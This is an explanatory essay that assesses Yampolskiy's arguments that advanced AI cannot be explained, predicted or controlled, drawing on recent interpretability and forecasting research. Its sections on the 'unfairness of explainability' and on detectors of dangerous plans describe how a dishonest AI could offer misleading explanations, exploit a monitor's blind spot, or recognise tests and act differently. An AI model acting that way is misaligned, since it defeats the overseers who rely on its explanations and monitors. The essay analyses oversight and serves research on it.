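# The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled: impossibility results and what they imply for extinction risk

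## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is the field of research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most researchers in the field work on the assumption that people can control advanced AI if they find the right methods. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and a few others reject that assumption. They hold that humans cannot stay safely in control of an AI more intelligent than they are, whatever its design, a position called the uncontrollability thesis. The extreme case is a superintelligence, which outperforms every human in every cognitive domain. Yampolskiy links the thesis to his estimate that AI has a 99.9 percent or higher chance of destroying humanity within a century.

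No superintelligence exists yet. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models carry out long tasks on their own and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they still fall short of a good employee in some ordinary professional work.

### How the thesis developed

The earliest paper in this line, *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016), is more about mathematics than AI. Yampolskiy asked who or what checks a proof, and who checks the checker. He uses "verifier" to mean anything that checks a proof step by step, whether a mathematician, a program or the whole mathematical community. Every verifier can make mistakes, so each needs another to check it. In practice the chain usually stops at a single human being, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. He concluded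 that checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct but cannot make it certain, and he extended the point to software and AI. This conclusion is the basis for what he calls unverifiability, the claim that no procedure can establish with certainty that an arbitrary advanced AI will behave safely.

The same paper contains an early form of the uncontrollability thesis. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely physicists determine a particle's position, the less precisely they can determine its momentum. Yampolskiy proposed a similar tradeoff between capability and control, in which the more capable an intelligent system is, the less likely people are to be able to predict, control or verify it. He offered this as an analogy, without an inequality like Heisenberg's to quantify the tradeoff.

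In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that humans cannot precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's actions, even when they know its goals. A month later, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) added two claims about explanation. Unexplainability is the claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable to humans. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some AI decisions, no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation.

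The conclusions of these early papers were fairly mild. In 2016 Yampolskiy wrote that probabilistic checking should give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In the paper on prediction, he held that perfectly safe AI will always be out of reach, but that people can still strive for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design. A year later, in *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) again called safer AI the best anyone can hope for, but said it was not enough where human survival is at stake. For risks of that size, he wrote, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Much of the difference between the mild and severe conclusions comes from a change in how much safety counts as enough, which is a judgment about acceptable risk and does not follow from any theorem.

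A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2022 with almost the same abstract. Yampolskiy (2024) then covered the papers' subjects in successive chapters of a book, *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and added chapters on accidents, personhood and consciousness.

### The control problem and four kinds of control

Writers on AI have used the phrase "control problem" for different things. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of it and of related terms. Some of the writers he quotes want highly intelligent systems to remain strictly under human control. Others want only an AI that produces good outcomes when run, which it could do without ever following an order. Yampolskiy combines the two aims, defining the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

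That sentence contains three conditions, and the thesis denies only that people can have all three together. If people never built a superior intelligence, they would keep whatever control they have now but forgo the benefit. A superintelligence that ran the world kindly and well would bring safety and benefit without human control. An AI that carried out every order would leave people in control but exposed to the consequences of a fatal order. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of limits on what AI and its makers can do, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) separate control from safety more formally. They define control as system A's ability to influence system B to bring about the states of the world that A wants, and safety as not leaving the states that one wants. They add that control in this sense does not secure safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves.

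To show what "control" might mean, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a smart self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the AI takes the order literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it follows the order with some common sense and pulls over at the first safe opportunity, perhaps onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and drives to the first rest stop. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

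Across these four kinds of control, from explicit to delegated, the AI relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgment. Yampolskiy thinks each has a drawback. Under explicit control, a person can give a contradictory or malicious order, and the AI will act on it. Delegated control prevents this by taking the decision away from the person. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that trade some safety for some control, or the reverse, and guarantee neither. Under aligned control, for instance, the AI might drive to a rest stop when the passenger wanted to stop because they smelled smoke. He also considers a fifth arrangement, merging human and machine into a cyborg, but rejects it because he thinks the human brain would become a bottleneck as the machine part improved.

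A good human chauffeur works by something between implicit and aligned control. The chauffeur sometimes misjudges what the passenger wants, but few passengers would say they had therefore lost control of the car. Whether all four kinds of control fail depends heavily on the requirement of a "guarantee". Yampolskiy answers that society will not tolerate from a machine even the error rate it accepts from people, least of all from one so capable. That answer is somewhat persuasive for a superintelligence, because a single error might be irreversible, but much less so for a car.

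### Why he analyses only the worst case

Yampolskiy's argument covers only what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively. Such a system would rewrite itself to become more capable, then use the added capability to rewrite itself again. He assumes there is only one such system, since he expects several to be harder to make safe. He leaves the easy and average cases to future work. He says a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, for example, is fully controllable, explainable and safe because people can verify its source code.

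His reasons for this choice come partly from computer science, where people who study algorithms or design codes look at the worst case because it shows the least that a complete solution will require. A method that controlled the hardest kind of AI should also handle the easier kinds. He adds that people will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances, and that, unlike with weaker systems, they may not get a second attempt if they fail.

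A method that could control a self-improving superintelligence would also work on easier cases, but if no such method exists, people may still be able to control weaker systems or systems that cannot rewrite themselves. Programmers routinely solve large practical instances of problems whose worst cases no known algorithm can handle. The impossibility thesis therefore matters much for the actual future only if somebody builds the worst case. Yampolskiy expects that somebody will, which is a forecast about people and institutions. He also opposes building such a system, which would make little sense if he thought the outcome wholly fixed.

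### Two meanings of "impossible"

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of conditions. One of the examples that Brcic and Yampolskiy give is Fermat's Last Theorem: when n is a whole number greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c for which

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for every whole number n greater than 2, so no search will find one. But the theorem applies only under those conditions. Solutions are easy to find if n can equal 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5², and near misses exist when n is 3. For example, 6³ + 8³ is 728, one less than 9³. Impossibility results about AI are also limited to their conditions, which in many cases include perfect accuracy or complete certainty. If an engineer can accept a little less, the proof may not apply.

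In ordinary speech, people call things impossible on much weaker grounds than proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped start the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now an AI safety organisation, distinguished two senses of the word in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008). It can mean a mathematical proof from specified axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." His example of the strict sense is the perpetual motion machine. Because people understand gears, they can prove that no arrangement of gears obeying known physics will run forever. His example of the loose sense is his own early view of building a friendly AI, a problem he at first ignored because it seemed obviously impossible and later came to regard as merely extremely difficult. He admitted that he had only ever used the word in the loose sense.

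Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and says that he seeks to show impossibility in the strict sense. His 2020 paper contains both kinds of argument. It includes short proofs and established theorems from other fields, as well as several pages of quotations from people who doubt that anyone can control advanced AI, which he notes lack proof or rigour. He also argues that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally rule out unsolvability before they invest in a problem. He is right that no such proof has been published, but this shows only that the question is open, not that control is impossible.

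Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the lack of results. In Christiano's view, researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and early failures are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce such a proof. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, stresses that a strict impossibility claim must cover every possible mind and every approach that anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. The phrase "whatever its design" makes the uncontrollability thesis a claim of this breadth.

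### Five classes of impossibility result

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results that bear on AI into five classes by the mechanism that produces the limit. They see a mismatch of size behind most of them, for example between a finite record of observations and an unlimited number of theories that fit it.

- Deduction: no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about it.
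- Indistinguishability: different inner workings can produce identical behaviour, and then no amount of observation will tell them apart.
- Induction: a finite amount of experience fits many models of the world, which disagree about cases that nobody has yet seen.
- Trade-offs: some goals conflict, so that no choice is best on all of them at once.
- Intractability: an answer exists in principle, but reaching it takes more time, memory or computing power than anyone has.

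The survey, which also grades each proof for rigour, places unverifiability, unexplainability and uncontrollability under deduction, and unpredictability under induction. The classes are useful mainly because they suggest different ways around a limit. More data can help with induction if one also makes some assumptions about the world, but data alone cannot help where two systems behave identically. Faster computers ease some of the limits of intractability, but they cannot answer a question that no algorithm can settle. For such questions, people have to accept an answer that is less than certain or restrict themselves to systems simple enough to check. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security, which is a narrower claim than the uncontrollability thesis.

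### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the case for near-certain extinction runs as follows.

1. People cannot fully explain, predict or verify what an advanced AI does. Nor can they fully achieve value specification, which means stating what people want in a form that an AI can act on.
2. These limits together make it impossible to stay safely in control of a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controls will bring about human extinction.
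4. The chance of extinction within a century is therefore at least 99.9 percent.

Mathematics can establish some of the separate limits, but they imply that advanced AI is uncontrollable only if control requires the perfect explanation, prediction or verification that the proofs rule out. The claim about extinction also depends on what an uncontrolled AI would do and whether people could survive it. Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. The figure of 99.9 percent also depends on the probability that somebody builds such a system within the hundred years, which is not part of any of the theorems.

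## Whether an AI's decisions can be explained

The first step of Yampolskiy's argument is that people cannot fully explain what an advanced AI does. He illustrates this with a mortgage lender whose neural network looks at a hundred facts about each applicant and answers yes or no. A neural network is a program built from many simple units that combine numbers using weights learned from data. The lender could give a rejected applicant all hundred facts and every weight, but the applicant would learn little from them. If the lender named only the one or two facts that counted most, the applicant would understand the explanation, but it would not be fully accurate, because the other facts also contributed.

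Suppose, for simplicity, that the network adds up points and approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant's income adds 3 points and a good repayment record adds 2, while the other 98 facts together take away 6. The total is −1, so the network rejects the application. A short explanation that included only the two most important facts would give a score of 5, wrongly suggesting that the applicant got the loan.

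Large networks have billions of weights, and the only complete explanation of a decision is the whole computation. Yampolskiy points out that such an explanation is a copy of the model. He concludes that people can make an explanation easier to understand only by making it less accurate. He bases his claim of unexplainability on this trade-off. His related claim of incomprehensibility is that, for some decisions, no person can fully understand a completely accurate explanation.

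### Explanation as compression and as proof

Yampolskiy supports the trade-off by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing any information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so by the pigeonhole principle no method can give every string its own shorter version. If a string encodes each decision together with the data and model behind it, some decisions have no shorter description that preserves everything.

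The counting is correct, and it even shows that fewer than one string in 500 can shrink by ten digits or more. But photographs and text can be compressed because they contain patterns that random strings lack. A trained network also relies on patterns in its data, so its decisions may be compressible too. An explanation can also leave out whatever made no difference to the decision. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, but he advises against it because the AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. A bank or hospital might gladly accept some worse decisions in order to have every decision explained.

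Yampolskiy also argues that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to read, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements cannot be proved from the chosen axioms. He maps decisions onto mathematical statements and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this mapping may not preserve what the decisions were about.

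Why a chess program sacrificed its queen is a different question from whether the sacrifice was a good move. It may be impossible to prove that the move was good. But if the program has finished running, anyone with the program and its input can in principle list the steps it took, and that list proves that the program produces this move from this input. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof. The list may be far too long to read, but that is a limit on people's time and memory.

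In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as unproven. They note that the 2019 paper does not define how to measure accuracy and vaguely equates understanding with checking a proof.

### The limits of a human mind

The claim that some explanations would be too complex for people to understand is more plausible. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. In principle, a programmer could turn any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, and a person could read each line without understanding the whole. Yampolskiy also suggests that no one could grasp a concept that required an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This is a guess, because IQ tests compare people with one another and don't measure the difficulty of concepts.

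Yampolskiy adds a pigeonhole argument. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, but there are infinitely many possible minds, so some of them have far more states than a human mind. He concludes that people can never fully understand those minds. But understanding something does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. A mechanical counter with enough digits has more states than any brain, yet a child can learn how it works. When one wheel passes nine, it returns to zero and the next wheel moves forward by one. The argument works only for minds too irregular to summarise in rules, and nobody knows how irregular a superintelligence would be.

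Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Charlesworth, who asked whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence if it existed. As Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the theorem, an agent comprehends a program if it can produce correct proofs about it, including proofs about whether the program will halt. Charlesworth proved that no agent can fully comprehend itself in this sense, even if the definition allows agents to make some mistakes. Yampolskiy infers that an AI that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself.

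This is a sound reason to doubt that an AI could give a complete account of itself. But an overseer needs to understand a different system, and the theorem does not rule that out. The theorem also applies to people. Yampolskiy mentions experiments on split-brain patients, who often made up reasons for what they had just done. Courts and employers still hold people to account by comparing their explanations with records and other testimony.

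### When the AI wants to mislead

An AI might also give a misleading explanation on purpose. Brcic and Yampolskiy analyse this case in a theorem they call the unfairness of explainability. A decision-maker makes a decision, and an explainer gives an explanation that is simpler than the process that led to the decision. A verifier reads the explanation and either accepts or vetoes the decision. If the verifier accepts a harmful decision, a dishonest decision-maker receives a reward, which Brcic and Yampolskiy call its "malignant gain".

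An AI that buys supplies for a hospital might secretly favour a company that has promised it extra computing power. It could explain, truthfully, that this company delivers fastest, and a verifier would approve the decision because the reason is sensible and fits. According to the first part of the theorem, several simplified explanations can fit the same decision, and a verifier cannot tell them apart without the full record of the computation or something equivalent.

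The second part is about how much the decision-maker can gain. Let f(D, C) be its reward when it makes decision D and the verifier reaches verdict C. If the AI explains its own decisions, it can search for the pair of D and A that maximises

f(D, V(A))

If a separate program provides the explanation, the AI controls only D and has to maximise

f(D, V(E(M, D)))

The AI then has to predict the explainer's behaviour as well as the verifier's. In either case, it can gain more if it predicts them better. An AI that knew nothing about them would have no reason to prefer one strategy to another. But to make an AI useful, its makers have to teach it something about what people want, and it could use that knowledge to deceive people.

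Brcic and Yampolskiy describe their proof as a sketch. It assumes a verifier who knows only which explanations fit the decisions made so far, whereas a real overseer can run experiments. The hospital could give its AI the same order again but with a slower delivery time for the favoured company. If the AI still chose that company, delivery speed could not be the whole reason. The theorem does identify a real advantage for a dishonest AI, which can choose what to leave out. It also suggests using a separate explainer and keeping the AI from learning how that explainer works.

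Even without deception, a convincing but wrong explanation is easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how several popular methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Its examples support the theorem's point about plausible explanations, but the approach it recommends does not require reading the whole computation.

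### What an overseer needs to know

In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy connects these limits to control by quoting Bill Hibbard, another writer on AI safety. Hibbard argues that people who cannot comprehend an AI's thoughts will be unable to work out how conflicts between its interests and theirs affect what it does. In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy also warns that people could not learn from an AI's failures if they could not explain them. He adds that people who got used to accepting an AI's answers without explanations might not notice when it began to manipulate them.

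These are good reasons to want explanations, but few require a complete one. A customs officer can find a gun with an X-ray machine without listing everything in the suitcase. Similarly, an overseer could stop a dangerous plan after learning only that it involved disabling the AI's monitoring. Rice's theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but an imperfect detector could still catch many dangerous plans.

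How reliable a detector of dangerous plans needs to be depends on how the AI might cause harm. Suppose the detector has a 90 percent chance of catching each dangerous plan, independently of the others. It would have only about a 35 percent chance of catching all of ten such plans, which is far too low if a single miss could be fatal. But if one plan required three separate steps, and the detector had an independent 90 percent chance of catching each step, the plan would go unnoticed only one time in a thousand. A dishonest AI could invalidate this calculation by finding a blind spot in the detector and using it at every step.

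Yampolskiy writes that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". The difference matters most if the AI can hide dangerous reasoning in the part that people do not understand. A partial explanation is much more useful if its gaps are unrelated to that reasoning.

### What researchers can read in current models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. Many had come to believe that individual neurons were a poor place to look, because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model for how understandable they were, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

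More recently, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the open language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He argues that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are responding to extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the percentages as rough estimates, since they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations researchers include.

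In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict what the neurons do. They used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they tested in a Qwen model. A judge model that read a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neurons off that such a replacement could repair. These tests are better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would usually fail them. The researchers also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

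Anthropic's work also weakens the idea that knowledge spread across a network must be unreadable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron, for example, adds the name John both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

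For narrow tasks, a useful explanation can be quite small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects. A full account of a model's behaviour on ordinary text is much larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

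Nobody can keep 286,000 neurons in mind at once, even with a clear label for each, and someone who knew every label could still miss what the neurons do together. The research on neurons therefore undermines the view of AI as a black box more than it undermines Yampolskiy's claim about complete explanations. Some experts doubt that it undermines even the black-box view. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

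### Translating an AI's thoughts into text

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

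*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of numbers representing part of the model's internal state and describes it in words. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

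Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed the findings with other methods. This matters to an overseer because a model that recognises a test might behave differently when it is not being tested. The researchers found these cases without completely explaining any of the model's decisions. However, the method's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could help with the reconstruction and still mislead a human reader.

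Single neurons can also serve as partial explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models. In one case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone who checked only the models' answers could have missed.

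Tools that read a model's internal activity are becoming more important because models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their thinking internally, overseers lose written reasoning as one of the easiest partial explanations to obtain.

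So far, researchers have tested these tools on models whose thoughts can often be put into human words. A superintelligence might use concepts that no human has, and a tool translating its thoughts would have to use the nearest familiar words. The translation could still reveal a plan to shut down a power grid if it mentioned the grid and the shutdown. But if the harm depended on a step that people had no concept for, the translation might make the plan sound harmless.

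## Whether a smarter system's behaviour can be predicted

People who cannot fully understand an AI's reasoning might still be able to foresee what it will do. Yampolskiy's claim of unpredictability is that they cannot foresee its every action exactly if it is smarter than they are. His 2019 paper gives a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes.
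2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. The supposition in step 1 must therefore be false.

The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He once tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) later extended the problem to forecasting. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future".

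Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the idea more cautiously than Yampolskiy does, limiting it to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people who predict without the help of a machine.

### What the proof establishes

Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that a person will mispredict at least one of the system's decisions. Many others may still be easy to predict. If a chess engine has only one legal move, for example, anyone who knows the rules can name it. An overseer cares most about a few decisions, such as whether an AI will let people switch it off, and the proof doesn't show whether those are among the unpredictable ones.

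Yampolskiy himself writes that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient. For control, that question matters more than whether perfect prediction is possible.

The inference from step 2 to step 3 is also weaker than it looks. Someone with a second copy of a chess engine can give it the same position and settings and learn the first engine's move in advance, even if they could not have found that move unaided. Overseers could likewise run a copy of an AI in a simulated environment before letting the original act. The forecast would be reliable only if the copy received the same information as the original and did not behave differently because it recognised a test. METR's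 *Notes*, a series of research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. That definition has to leave out any domain people have already mastered. If it required a system to outperform every human at tic-tac-toe, for example, no system could qualify, because a person who plays perfectly never loses.

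Predictability also depends on whether the system thinks better than people or only faster. Vinge imagined a human-like mind running a million times as fast as ours. One second of its thinking would take a person about eleven and a half days. With enough time, a person might work out everything it would decide, but the answer would come too late to be useful. Vinge contrasted this with a qualitatively better mind, and doubted that even a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight. The proof is most convincing for a mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, because extra time would not help us predict what it would do.

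### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose a club player had an even chance of guessing each of its moves. The chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, yet the player could still predict with near certainty that Deep Blue would win.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to explain how both can be true. Before each move, the player assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which is best, each gets 5 percent. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the forecast of the game's result is very different. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the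 player had considered, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The forecasts of the result differ because the player knows that Deep Blue selects moves that help it win.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict the destination, because they know the friend wants to get there and is able to. One reader replied that any control system works this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

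Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions, and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step. But he suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. This rule seems doubtful for individual moves. As Yudkowsky points out, a weak chess player would make the same guesses about Kasparov's next move as about an ordinary grandmaster's, even though Kasparov would win more often.

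### Which predictions control needs

A chess player can correctly predict defeat without being able to prevent it. To control an AI, people would need to predict the outcome before running the system, and be able to choose another design if they disliked the prediction.

To predict that a capable AI will produce a good outcome, people also need to know its goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion by which it chose its moves. Developers of modern AI shape a model's behaviour through training, and they may be wrong about what it has learned to pursue. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know a city can't predict the turns of a driver who does, whether the driver is a friend or a kidnapper. A passenger who mistook a kidnapper for a friend would be confidently wrong about the destination, and a more capable kidnapper would be more likely to get the car somewhere the passenger did not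 want to go.

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not be able to predict the side effects of how it pursues that goal. Yampolskiy points out that any desirable state of the world can be reached in countless ways, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. In chess, the rules prevent such side effects. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice who cannot foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it will not upset the board. Predictions of what a system will not or cannot do may be the most useful ones for control. A bank that lets an AI trade shares does not have to foresee each trade if it can be sure that the AI cannot spend more than a fixed amount.

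It is much less clear how firmly such limits would hold against a superintelligence. Yampolskiy's paper includes arguments on both sides. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although their brains were much the same. On the other hand, people understand chemistry well enough to say that even a superintelligence probably could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks they might predict much more from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, though this assumes the builders manage to pass those values on.

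Limits set by physics are the most dependable, but a system could still do a lot of harm within them. A limit such as "the guard will never agree to open the door" is much less dependable, because nobody knows everything that might persuade a guard.

Yampolskiy himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue certain intermediate goals, whatever they ultimately want. His forecast of extinction also depends on predicting what an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause. He therefore needs outcomes to be predictable even where actions are not.

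### Forecasting success on individual tasks

Researchers have begun to measure how well they can make the statistical predictions that Yampolskiy accepts are possible. Average scores are a poor basis for these predictions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of a model that averages 79.8 percent on a mathematics test. That average is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be easy.

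Zhou and colleagues used an AI model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. They estimated the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. If a question requires level 4 of an ability and a model has only level 2, the method predicts that the model will fail. It predicted results on individual questions better than the methods they compared it with, especially on unfamiliar tasks and tests.

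Forecasts are less impressive for AI agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, gathered the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. From these results they estimated an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each task, using the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

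An agent whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds about 73 percent of the time.

Krsteski and Meyer then tried to predict how difficult tasks were without using any agent's results on them. They compared the predicted order of difficulty with the order they had estimated from agents' results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The best predictor reached 0.399 when it was trained on similar tasks, but only 0.225 on benchmarks left out of its training. A predictor that used only the length of the task description scored about 0.1 or less in both tests.

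Predictors can easily look better than they are. A common measure, called AUC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gets 0.5. Ge and colleagues (2026) used it in *Agent psychometrics* to evaluate forecasts for coding agents. Krsteski and Meyer showed that a predictor could get 0.715 while treating every task as equally difficult, because some agents are better than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the related problem that a predictor may recognise a hard task but be unable to tell which of several attempts at it will fail. An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent halfway needs to predict whether the current attempt will fail.

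All these forecasts concern success at tasks people chose, judged by standards people set. They support the view that AI behaviour is partly predictable, but they do not test whether anyone could foresee what a model would do to pursue a goal its developers did not know about.

### When a steady trend breaks

Overseers also want to know how capable future models will be, so they can prepare safeguards in time. One indicator is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this figure for 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5.

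*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the old trend by six months would have expected a fall of 0.011, whereas the new trend gives 0.078.

A forecaster with more information might have done better. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the bend matches what was publicly known about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research produced results all at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation. If it is right, someone who knew why progress had been slow could have expected it to speed up, though perhaps without knowing when.

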